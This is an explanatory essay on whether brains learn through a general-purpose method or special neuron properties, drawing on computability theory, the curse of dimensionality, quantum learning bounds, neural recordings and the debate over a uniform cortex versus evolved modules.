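# Does the brain learn by a general-purpose method or by special properties of neurons?

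## What is in dispute about how brains learn?

People learn from senses that deliver millions of signals at once, and they pick up skills, such as driving and programming, that their distant ancestors never needed. Researchers have two broad explanations. One is that the brain runs a general-purpose learning system, which uses the same method on many kinds of input and makes only broad assumptions about the world. If so, ordinary computers could run the method too. The other is that neurons have an exotic property, meaning a physical feature that contributes to learning and that digital chips either cannot reproduce or cannot reproduce practically.

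The brain could learn by a general-purpose method and also rely on special properties of neurons. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company SSI and previously worked at Google and OpenAI, allowed for both in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He noted that people learn mathematics and coding well, though evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He took this as a sign that "some machine learning principle" exists that would let machines learn as well as people do, but declined to describe it. He also raised the possibility, without offering measurements, that neurons "do more compute than we think". If they do, and if the extra computing matters, the principle alone might not be enough.

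### Neurons and chips

A neuron receives and combines signals through branching fibres called dendrites. If the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that affects other neurons through synapses, junctions whose strength can change with experience. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, notes of a conversation with a neuroscientist, distinguishes this fast signalling from learning, which consists of changes to neurons and synapses over time. It also includes categories for less familiar signals and for unknowns. A human brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). Much of the learning involved in perceiving, speaking and planning happens in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

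A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Chips combine billions of them into circuits that do arithmetic. An artificial neural network is a program that runs on such chips. Its units are only loosely like neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and puts the sum through a simple formula. Training changes the weights, much as experience changes synapses.

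### Method and hardware

Arguments about how the brain learns often confuse two questions that can be answered independently. The first is about method: whether the brain uses one learning procedure for most things, or many procedures that evolution shaped for particular tasks. The second is about hardware: whether chips could do the work of neurons at an affordable cost.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours a general method on ordinary hardware. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, he called the brain "a biological approximation to a Turing machine", an idealised computer, and said that in theory it could learn anything computable. Cannell's essay argues similarly, against the "evolved modularity" of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that the mind is a collection of separate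 programs for problems such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. The two sides disagree deeply about method but hardly at all about hardware, because Cosmides and Tooby's programs are also algorithms and nothing in their theory stops a computer from running them.

| | Ordinary hardware | Exotic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **General method** | Hassabis; Cannell's universal learning machine | Sutskever's possibility, if the neurons' extra computing is too costly to copy |
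| **Specialised methods** | Cosmides and Tooby's evolved modules | Hypothetical: a face-recognition circuit that evolution built around a process chips cannot afford |

Few people's views fit entirely in one cell, and the method axis is better thought of as a scale. Hassabis grants that any finite learner must specialise to some degree. Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist in the Open Philanthropy notes, spoke to Patel in a December 2025 interview, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suggested that the cortex may be a very general prediction engine, but that evolution trains it with many specific cost functions, which are scores that measure how well a learner is doing.

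The top right cell is coherent, even though people usually offer exotic neurons as an alternative to a general method. A method specifies only which steps to take, and the hardware determines how much time and other resources each step needs. For example, a known method for factoring large numbers turns the task into finding how often a certain sequence repeats. An ordinary computer can complete this method, but with known algorithms the repeat-finding step takes it vastly longer than it would take a large quantum computer, which computes with quantum states.

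The brain might learn by a general method that still depends on a special property of neurons. It could predict the next input, compare the prediction with what arrives and adjust connections to reduce the error, but a step in that process might be quick for neurons and very slow for transistors. Marblestone described a mild version of this idea, which some researchers take seriously. Neurons fire partly at random, so they may produce random samples without extra effort, whereas a computer has to run code to generate them. Chips can generate random numbers with little computation, so this isn't an exotic property, but the example shows how a general learning method could make use of one.

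We can therefore infer little about the brain's hardware from evidence about its learning method. Even if one patch of cortex can learn many different tasks, doing the same with transistors might be too expensive. Conversely, intricate chemistry inside a neuron would not show that the brain learns by a set of specialised tricks.

### What "transistors cannot reproduce it" can mean

People who say that chips cannot do what neurons do may be making any of three claims, and the claims differ enormously in strength.

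The strongest claim is that neurons do something uncomputable, meaning that no program would give the right results, however much time and memory it had. Abhinav Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind*, argues that people can decide problems that no Turing machine can, and attributes this ability to quantum effects in the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known proponent of this kind of view.

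A weaker claim is that a computer could do the job, but at *exponential cost*. Each part added to the system multiplies the cost of simulating it. If the cost doubles with each part, then 50 parts multiply it by about 10¹⁵ and 100 parts by about 10³⁰. Better chips are almost no help here, since a computer twice as fast can handle exactly one more part. (The curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in data or computation that a problem can demand as its inputs gain dimensions, is a different thing. It belongs to the problem, and neurons face it as much as chips do.)

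The weakest claim is that a computer could do the job but would need more energy or chips than the brain by a large *constant factor*. The factor stays the same as brains get larger, so copying a brain twice the size takes twice as much. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If the factor were a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the computer would need 20 megawatts, which is a lot of electricity for one learner but well within what engineers can supply. The factor can also shrink as chips improve. Sutskever's remark is most naturally read as a version of this claim, because it concerns how much computing is needed.

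### The Church-Turing thesis

Two principles from computer science bear on these claims, and people often take them to prove more than they do.

In the mid-1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently put forward what is now called the Church-Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. A method is effective if it is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other, and modern digital computers can do the same until they run out of time or memory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. There are still problems that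 computers cannot solve. For example, no Turing machine can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Philosophers have sometimes taken the Church-Turing thesis to settle whether a computer could simulate a brain. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the answer was trivially yes, because a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) objects that Church and Turing were writing about human clerks who calculate by rote. Their arguments don't support a claim about physical systems in general, so they leave open whether a neuron can do something a clerk could not.

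Searle's argument requires a physical principle, which the encyclopedia calls the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. An uncomputable process in neurons, one that no program could even approximate, would contradict this principle but not necessarily the original Church-Turing thesis of the 1930s. Muraleedharan presents the argument about human decisions as a refutation of the Church-Turing thesis, but if people reach those decisions by insight, the original thesis never covered them.

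The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the truth of the physical thesis as an open question. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Computational Complexity and Consciousness* that the indications in its favour are "pretty strong". We can at least describe a machine that would violate the thesis. A Turing machine that performed each step in half the time of the step before would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first one, and so could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops. Nobody has shown that physics permits such a machine. Anyone who claims that neurons do something uncomputable has to find something comparably powerful in living tissue, and then show that learning depends on it.

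### The efficiency version

The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any "reasonable" model of computation with at most polynomial overhead, as Aharonov and Vazirani put it in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012). If the original takes T steps, the simulation takes at most p(T) steps, where p is a polynomial such as T² or 5T³. For large T, a polynomial is far smaller than 2ᵀ. The word "reasonable" excludes devices that do infinitely precise arithmetic in a single step, because noise would spoil the precision in any real machine. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) quotes a 1986 wording for analogue computers, which work with continuous quantities, as neurons partly do. In that wording, the time a digital computer needs is at most a polynomial function of the resources the analogue one uses.

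This thesis would be wrong if chips needed exponential computing resources to imitate neurons. But that would have to be true of every possible program, not just those written so far. This is very hard to establish, as the history of quantum computing shows.

Quantum computers are the leading candidate for a real violation. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that experiments have already shown one, on the nearly useless task of sampling the outputs of random quantum circuits. Google made the first claim in 2019 with 53 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and experiments have since reached 98. Researchers later matched the 2019 result on classical computers, but not the larger experiments of this type. Fewer than half of the scientists Hangleiter informally polled believed that anyone had achieved an advantage. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture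 for Entangled Physical States* (2026) cautions that better classical algorithms can later change how an experiment looks. Hangleiter's case seems strong for the recent experiments, but it rests partly on extrapolation from smaller circuits and on the assumption that no much better classical algorithm exists.

If quantum computers do break the efficiency thesis, a revised form survives. *How Quantum Computers Fail* (2011) states it as the claim that a quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any realistic model of computation. Someone who believes that simulating neurons takes exponential resources could therefore argue that neurons work as quantum computers, which would violate only the classical form of the thesis. Engineers might then hope to copy neurons with quantum hardware. Claiming that even quantum computers couldn't simulate neurons efficiently would be much bolder, because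 it would violate both forms.

A constant overhead, however large, contradicts none of these principles. If a chip needs a billion operations for each step of neural activity, then p(T) is a billion times T, which is still a polynomial. So no one can rule out an impractically large constant by citing Church and Turing. The same is true of an overhead that grows as the square or cube of the brain's size. Only measurements of neurons and chips can decide these cases.

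### Unknown brains and complicated cells

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue against machine intelligence on the grounds that no one can ever obtain an adequate model of a brain. In their view, nobody will know the brain's dynamics, because a full physical description would have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This sounds like the claim that the brain is uncomputable, but they say explicitly that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

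This is a limit on knowledge, and it would hold even if transistors could match everything in a neuron. It is a serious objection to a plan to copy a particular brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to a plan to find the brain's learning method, since a method may be far simpler than the tissue that carries it out. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that intelligence needs the whole system, since even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair it. But that impairment shows only that a brain is easy to disrupt. A computer is also easy to disrupt, even though its programs do not depend on the position of every atom in it.

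A neuron can also be very complicated and still be easy to imitate. Patel asked Marblestone whether all the molecular activity inside neurons does computing of its own, or is just what a cell must go through to adjust a synapse. Marblestone leaned towards the second answer. To rescale all its synapses together, a neuron probably has to send a signal to its nucleus, which then has to send something back out to every synapse, all through molecular machines and with no central controller. A computer only has to find the weights and change them. The difficulty of imitating a neuron depends on how hard the useful result is to compute, and the number of molecules involved is a poor guide to that.

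Marblestone did allow that some cells seem to have a kind of memory outside their synapses. If a flash of light regularly comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to shut the eye at the right moment. The body of a single cell in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, appears to store the delay between the flash and the puff, though a program can store the same delay as one number.

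## How can any learner cope with inputs of very many dimensions?

An input has as many dimensions as it has separate numbers, so a one-megapixel grey photograph has a million. By 1961 the mathematician Richard Bellman had named the curse of dimensionality, the way a problem's difficulty can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. Bellman worked on dynamic programming, which plans by finding the best action for every state a system could be in. If each variable can take 100 values, a system with 3 variables has a million states. A robot arm with 7 joints, each with a position and a speed, has 14 variables and 10²⁸ states, far too many for any computer to check.

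*The Curse of Dimensionality Problem*, the abstract of a 2009 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, noted that mathematicians and engineers had written a great deal about the curse, but that researchers knew little about how the brain solves such problems "with relative ease". It suggested that the engineers' methods might explain how the brain does this. If those methods are good enough, the brain's ability to learn from millions of signals at once is no reason to think that neurons have an exotic property.

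### How quickly the cost grows

An image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Suppose a learner must sort such images into two categories and knows nothing about how the category depends on the pixels. If it had received a billion labelled images every second since the Big Bang, it would have seen about one in 3,000 of the possible images and would have to guess the categories of the rest.

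Most real problems are easier than this because similar inputs tend to have similar answers. Statisticians express this property as smoothness. Suppose a learner has n noisy examples of a function with d input dimensions, and the function has s derivatives of limited size. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best squared error any method can guarantee falls in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The case s = 1, where the function is never very steep, shows where the formula comes from. A learner can divide the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length h and estimate the function in each cube by averaging the examples in it. The true function varies within a cube by an amount proportional to h, which adds a squared error of about h². Each cube holds about n·hᵈ examples, so noise adds about 1/(n·hᵈ). Smaller cubes reduce the error from variation but leave fewer examples to average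 the noise away. The total error is smallest when the two errors are roughly equal, which makes it about n^(−2/(2+d)).

Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^(1+d/2s) times as much data:

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the error, s = 1 | Data needed to halve the error, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 times | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | 4 times |
| 100 | 2⁵¹ times, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ | 64 times |

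So the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. A very smooth function of 100 dimensions needs less extra data than a barely smooth function of 20. The formula also describes the hardest function that meets the smoothness condition, and a particular function may be much easier to learn.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Smoothness is one example of an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others. Every learner needs one. David Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996, now known as a "no free lunch" theorem. It shows that if all possible rules are equally likely, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

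With two categories, that accuracy is 50%. For any small image outside the learner's training examples, every rule that fits the examples and puts the image in category A has a counterpart that differs only in putting it in category B. Both rules fit the examples equally well, so the examples give no reason to prefer either rule.

General learning may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because the theorem averages mostly over rules that hardly ever matter. There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) ways to sort the small images into two categories. Computer programs of up to a billion bits can express at most about 2^(1,000,000,001) of them, a vanishingly small share, so almost every rule in the average is a patternless list of answers. The tasks people and animals face have much shorter descriptions, so a learner that favours rules with short descriptions can do well on many of them.

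Even a general-purpose learning system therefore relies on assumptions, though broad ones. Hassabis's claim that a brain could in theory learn anything computable can hold only with enough examples and time, since no learner can learn every computable rule quickly. The theorem also is not evidence for evolved modules over a universal learning machine, because both need an inductive bias. They differ in how narrow that bias is and how much of it had to evolve.

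### Assumptions that shrink the problem

A million-pixel camera photographs a cup on a turntable under a lamp of varying brightness. The turntable's angle and the lamp's brightness determine the whole picture, so all the possible pictures lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside a million-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, much real data lies near such surfaces, which have far fewer dimensions than the raw input. The error of a method that averages nearby examples can then fall at a rate set by the surface's dimension rather than the input's. With two dimensions and s = 1, halving the error takes only four times the data.

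A low-dimensional description is more plausible for a cup than for a street, where every person, car and shadow adds dimensions. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2020) wrote that the real world is high-dimensional and may not fit any low-dimensional model. Early AI programs did well with identically painted blocks under fixed lighting, but failed when the shapes, surfaces and light varied.

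Another approach uses locality and symmetry to reduce the number of weights a network must learn. If each of a million units receives every pixel of a million-pixel image, the network has 10¹² weights to learn. If each unit receives only a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the network has 9 million, and if all the units also share the same nine weights, it has only nine. Convolutional networks, long a standard design for recognising images, use both local patches and shared weights, though with many sets of weights rather than one. The design relies on nearby pixels being related and on a pattern such as an edge meaning the same thing wherever it appears. These networks would lose their advantage if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, even though the shuffled images would contain just as much information.

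A function is sparse if only a few of its inputs matter. Suppose that 3 of the 100 pixels in the small image determine its category, and the learner doesn't know which. There are 161,700 ways to choose three pixels and 256 ways to assign a yes or no to their values, so there are at most about 41 million possible rules. By a standard bound for finite lists of rules, about 410 random examples are enough to find a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. A laptop could check every rule, even though there are 10³⁰ possible inputs. But if the category depends on all the pixels, this search will find nothing useful.

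Random projection replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of random weighted sums of them, which requires no knowledge of which inputs matter. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that this nearly preserves the distances between points. For a million points, about 3,200 sums are enough to keep every squared distance within 20% of its original value, whether the points had ten thousand dimensions or ten billion. The method mainly saves computing and memory, and it relies on the distances between inputs being informative about the answer. If a learner knew only that the function was smooth, learning it would be nearly as hopeless in 3,200 dimensions as in ten billion.

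When a learner needs only an average, it can estimate it from random samples. For example, it can estimate what share of a population of images has a certain feature by drawing 10,000 images at random and counting those that have it. The standard error is at most half a percentage point, however many pixels the images have. By comparison, a grid with ten points along each of 100 dimensions would need 10¹⁰⁰ points. But the learner needs a way to draw from the right population, and random sampling is a poor way to find something rare. A learner looking for one particular image among 2¹⁰⁰ would almost certainly never draw it.

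### Functions built from simple parts

Many useful functions have a hierarchical structure. Edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects, much as words make up phrases and phrases make up sentences. Each step in computing such a function may combine only a few things, even when the final answer depends on all the inputs.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, worked out how much a neural network can gain from this. Shallow networks have a single layer of units between input and output, and deep ones have several. Both can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough, so the researchers compared how large each must be to guarantee an error below ε for a function of n inputs with m derivatives of limited size.

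A shallow network may need about ε^(−n/m) units, and no method does better if we know only how smooth the function is. But if the function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a tree, a deep network with the same tree structure needs only about (n−1)·ε^(−2/m) units. The tree has n−1 junctions, and each is a separate problem with two inputs. Errors stay small as they pass up the tree, because a smooth function turns a small error in its inputs into a small error in its output.

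For an error of 0.1, m = 1 and eight inputs, the formulas give 100 million units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors. For 64 inputs, they give 10⁶⁴ and 6,300. Poggio and colleagues also describe a quadratic expression in two variables raised to the power 1,024. A shallow network with 2,049 units can approximate it as closely as one likes. An 11-layer network can do so with 39 units, because squaring an expression ten times in a row raises it to the power 1,024.

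The shallow network's figures are the number of units needed to guarantee success on any function of a given smoothness. Some hierarchical functions may need fewer, although mathematicians have found particular functions for which the gap between shallow and deep networks is exponential. The deep network's structure need not match the function's tree exactly, as long as it contains that tree.

Poggio and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network shared weights across locations, and the other had separate weights at each location. Both clearly outperformed networks without local connections, so most of the benefit came from locality rather than weight sharing. Nobody has found a mechanism that copies synaptic strengths between neurons in different parts of the visual cortex, but a brain could still gain most of the advantage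 from local connections arranged in a hierarchy.

The assumption of simple parts also covers a very wide range of functions. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that every function a computer can evaluate in a polynomial number of steps is "compositionally sparse", meaning that it combines polynomially many smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. The proof translates the computer's steps into a circuit of simple logic gates, each with a few inputs. They argue that compositional sparsity explains why deep networks succeed where shallow ones fail.

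The result shows that deep networks of manageable size can represent practically any function we could hope to compute. But because nearly all these functions are compositionally sparse, sparsity alone cannot explain why some are easy to learn. Encryption, for example, is quick to compute and hence compositionally sparse, yet its designers make it as hard to learn from examples as they can. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this gap, citing a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich and others. The theorem implies that if secure encryption of a standard kind is possible, no efficient method can learn every compositionally sparse function from inputs and outputs alone.

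### Too few examples or too many steps

The curse of dimensionality, the difficulty of learning from inputs with very many dimensions, has a statistical form and a computational form. In the statistical form, the learner has too few examples to distinguish the right rule from other candidates. In the computational form, it has enough examples, but working out the rule would take too many steps.

A cipher with a 128-bit key shows the difference between having enough information and being able to extract it. A few messages and their encrypted versions are usually enough to identify the key, because hardly any wrong key would fit them all. But someone who tries the keys one by one may need 2¹²⁸ attempts, about 3 × 10³⁸, and a good cipher leaves no method that is much quicker. Milder cases arise in machine learning. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis,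 notes that for some hierarchical tasks a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to reconstruct the rule, although standard training methods cannot practically recover it. If the rule has no pattern, however, even an infinitely fast computer could only guess about the images it hasn't seen.

Faster or stranger hardware can help when learning takes too many steps, but it cannot make up for missing data. Suppose a brain learns a skill from 1,000 examples by a process that a digital computer can simulate only very slowly. Given the same examples, the same starting state, and enough time and memory, the computer would learn the same skill. The examples and the brain's inductive bias must therefore have contained enough information, and an exotic property of neurons could only have made the learning faster.

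When time is limited, computing power can partly make up for scarce data. A learner that can compare a trillion candidate rules might find the right one from 1,000 examples, while a learner with less computing power has to use a cruder method that needs a million examples. So if people learn from less data than machines do, as they seem to in some areas, one possible reason is that extra computing inside neurons lets them use the data more thoroughly.

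### What quantum learners can and cannot save

Quantum computers, which may be exponentially faster than ordinary chips at some tasks, are a good test of this argument. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016) asked in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* whether a quantum learner could also learn from fewer examples.

They used a standard model called "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the true one. It receives random labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1−δ, produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. An ordinary learner needs (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, where v is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension measures the richness of the class, not the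 number of dimensions in the input.

For the 10 by 10 images, the class of all possible rules has a VC dimension of 2¹⁰⁰, but the class of rules that compare a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold has a VC dimension of only 101. With this smaller class, a few thousand examples are enough for an error of 5%. This is the simplest example of how an inductive bias helps, and it helps only if some rule in the smaller class is right.

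Arunachalam and de Wolf studied a quantum learner that receives, as each example, a quantum superposition of all the labelled inputs, weighted by how likely each one is, instead of one random labelled input. They proved that even with this richer data, it still needs as many examples as an ordinary learner, up to a constant factor. They also proved this for "agnostic" learning, in which no rule in the class need be perfect and the dependence on VC dimension is v/ε². *Optimal lower bounds for Quantum Learning via Information Theory* (2023) later gave a different proof of the same bounds.

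The proof uses a source that nearly always sends the same uninformative input. The other v inputs have a total probability of only 4ε, and the rules can label them in any combination. To get its error below ε, the learner has to find the labels of at least three-quarters of them. An ordinary example reveals one of these labels only with probability 4ε, so the learner needs about v/ε examples. A quantum example contains all the labels at once, but the informative ones have so little weight that the learner can extract hardly more from it than from an ordinary example.

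The theorem applies to learners that must succeed whatever the source of the examples. If every input is known to be equally likely, quantum examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the rule is whether an odd or even number of pixels in some hidden set are black. An ordinary learner needs about as many examples as there are pixels, while a quantum learner needs a small, fixed number. But this advantage depends on receiving quantum examples. Whatever happens inside neurons, eyes and ears deliver ordinary data, as far as anyone knows, and an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could simulate what a quantum learner does with ordinary data.

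Arunachalam and de Wolf cite a class of rules that a quantum computer can learn in polynomial time from ordinary examples. An ordinary computer could do so only if it could quickly factor certain large numbers, which most experts believe is impossible. This fits the argument's prediction of a large saving in computing and none in data.

Limited memory makes the problem harder. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, studied learners that see ordinary examples one at a time and cannot store them all. In one task, the data keeps changing while the rule for classifying it stays roughly the same. They proved that a very small quantum computer can learn the rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. An ordinary machine with too little memory needs more examples than any polynomial function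 of that size, because it loses the partial information from one batch before it can combine it with the next.

So unusual hardware can reduce the amount of data needed, but only compared with ordinary hardware that is short of memory. Zhao and colleagues point out that the advantage disappears once the ordinary machine can store the dataset. Companies that train AI systems do store their data, so this advantage wouldn't let neurons learn from less data than practical computers need.

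### Why deep networks learn real data

Artificial networks running on ordinary chips learn from inputs with many thousands of dimensions. Sejnowski remarked that their success "should not be possible" according to the theory of how many examples learners need and how hard it is to find good weights. Even the small networks of the 1980s had far more weights than the statistical theory of the time seemed to allow, but they often did well on new data.

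Part of the explanation is that having very many dimensions, in the weights rather than in the input, can make learning easier. Training lowers a network's error by small steps, and it seldom gets stuck in a valley where the error is still high. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, explains why. A point is a valley only if the error rises in every direction around it. In a space with a billion weights that is extremely unlikely, except where the error is already near its minimum, so there is nearly always a direction that lowers the error. If each direction were equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the rest, then even 100 directions would all lead up only once in 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Real directions aren't independent, so this is only an intuition.

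A network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data, so success on new data needs its own explanation. The structure of the task explains part of it. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler, which shows that for functions built from simple parts, the error of a suitable deep network falls at a rate that depends on how many variables interact at each step, not on the total number of inputs. If a function of 100 inputs has smoothness s = 1 and combines only two values at a time, halving the error takes roughly 4 times the data instead of 2⁵¹ times. However, guarantees of this kind typically apply to the network that fits the data best, and don't show that ordinary training will find it.

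*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) tested networks on artificial data from a "random hierarchy model". In this model, each category can take the form of several equivalent combinations of high-level features, and each of those features can take the form of several combinations of lower-level ones, and so on, much as a writer can phrase one idea in many ways. Shallow networks suffered from the curse of dimensionality, while deep networks needed about c·mᴸ examples, where c is the number of categories, m is the number of equivalent versions of each feature and L is the number of levels.

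With 8 categories, 8 versions, 5 levels and two parts to each feature, the model can generate 8³², or about 10²⁹, different inputs of 32 symbols each. By the formula, a deep network needs only about 260,000 of them. With roughly that many inputs, correlations between small groups of input symbols and the category also stand out from chance. Interchangeable groups have the same correlations, so a network can learn to treat them alike, which simplifies the next level up.

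This explains why networks can learn hierarchical data but not ciphers, although both are built from simple parts. A good cipher leaves no useful correlation between any small piece of its input and its output, so a network has nothing from which to start learning. Photographs and sentences contain many such correlations. For example, ears are evidence of a cat even to a learner that recognizes nothing else in the picture. A teacher can also provide clues that the data lacks. Danhofer and colleagues show that a learner can learn any efficiently computable function if it gets separate training examples for each of the function's simple parts.

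The random hierarchy model is simplified, since real images and languages don't follow random rules that are equally rich at every level. According to Ganguli, a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with more data has emerged only recently. Researchers can explain how learners escape the curse of dimensionality better than they can predict how much data a given real task should take. But artificial networks running on chips already learn from high-dimensional input, so such learning doesn't require anything that chips cannot do, although brains may do it in some other, more efficient way.

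### How many dimensions neural activity has

If the brain copes by finding a low-dimensional surface in its input, neural activity might show it. The firing of 10,000 neurons at one moment is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Researchers can show an animal many images and measure how much of that space the responses fill. They often use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the responses vary most, then the direction that explains the most remaining variation, and so on.

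*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports recordings from about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, while awake mice saw 2,800 natural images. The experimenters showed each image at least twice to separate responses to the image from unrelated activity. The responses were high-dimensional. When their directions of variation were ranked from largest to smallest, the variance along the nth direction fell roughly as 1/n. The experimenters also proved that if the variance fell much more slowly, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image would dominate the response. The mouse cortex seemed to use about as many dimensions as it could while still responding similarly to similar images.

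*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the 1/n law. It used new statistical methods to separate signal from noise and found that the variance falls faster after the early directions, so the responses have substantially fewer dimensions than the 2019 result implied. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a pattern close to 1/n in macaque monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, too few to settle the matter.

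The number of dimensions also depends on how it is measured. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, reanalysed data from one of the 2019 mice. About 1,200 directions accounted for 95% of the variance. Many of those contributed very little, and a measure that gives more weight to the directions that contribute most came to about 140. Both figures could be high even if the activity lay on a curved surface of few dimensions, because such a surface can extend in many directions, as a coiled wire extends in three. So they also estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the surface. Their estimates were 189 and 215 for two recordings, with wide uncertainty, and they found no sign of strong curvature.

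These numbers partly reflect the experiment. When the mice saw only 32 images, the estimated intrinsic dimension fell to about 20, and no analysis could have found more than 32 dimensions in the responses. Fadanni and colleagues also trained artificial networks on 20 simple laboratory tasks, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, and found intrinsic dimensions mostly between 2 and 4. Animal experiments that use simple tasks have often found ten or fewer dimensions, which may reflect the tasks more than the brain.

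An intrinsic dimension of 150 or 200 is far below the number of neurons recorded, but it is much too high for smoothness alone to make learning practical. With s = 1 and 150 dimensions, halving the squared error would take 2⁷⁶ times as much data. A mouse that learns from what it sees must therefore also rely on other assumptions, perhaps that only a few of these dimensions matter for a given task, or that the task has simple parts. The recordings don't show which assumptions it uses, because they measure responses to images, not what the animal learns from them.

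## Is the cortex a general-purpose learning system?

Adults use particular patches of cortex to read, recognise faces and understand speech, and these patches lie in much the same places in nearly everyone. If the cortex learns by a general method, each patch may come to do its task mainly because of the signals it receives. If the mind consists of evolved modules, different patches evolved for different tasks.

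### The case for one method

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that cortical tissue has much the same structure everywhere. It usually has six layers, with similar kinds of cells connected in similar ways. Mountcastle proposed that every area performs the same basic operation and that its outside connections determine its function. On this view, visual cortex is visual because it receives signals from the eyes.

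Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer, developed the idea in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Hawkins proposed that the common operation is prediction, with each region learning which sequences tend to occur in its input and predicting what will come next. The region sends the one above it a short label for any sequence it recognises, along with any input it failed to predict.

Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* extends this to the whole brain. Cannell proposes that nothing is innate except the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. The cortex supplies general-purpose modules, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, learn to control how information moves between them. Reading and counting objects would then be learned programs that use several modules in turn.

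The way the cortex develops partly supports this view. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as an undifferentiated layered sheet. Genes then mark out regions, and neural activity helps to form the specialised structures within them. So areas begin to differ before experience can shape them. Adult areas also differ in their layers, which the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used to map dozens of them in the early twentieth century.

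Even perfectly uniform tissue would be weak evidence of a common method, since two identical computers can run different programs. Cannell also cites simulations in which many different learning algorithms reproduced features of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and calls this a "computational proof" of the single-algorithm hypothesis. But if many algorithms produce the same features, we cannot tell from those features which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether all its areas use the same one.

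### The case for many

Cosmides and Tooby argued that the mind has separate evolved programs because our ancestors' problems needed different solutions. For example, the qualities that make a good food do not make a good mate. They also argued that a learner with no built-in standards could not tell which outcomes were good for it and would have far too many interpretations of its experience to consider. The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised this view in *How the Mind Works* (1997), which compares the parts of the mind to the organs of the body.

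The argument about standards convincingly supports innate goals, but not innate methods of reaching them. The argument about too many interpretations applies to every learner, and a broad inductive bias may be enough to answer it.

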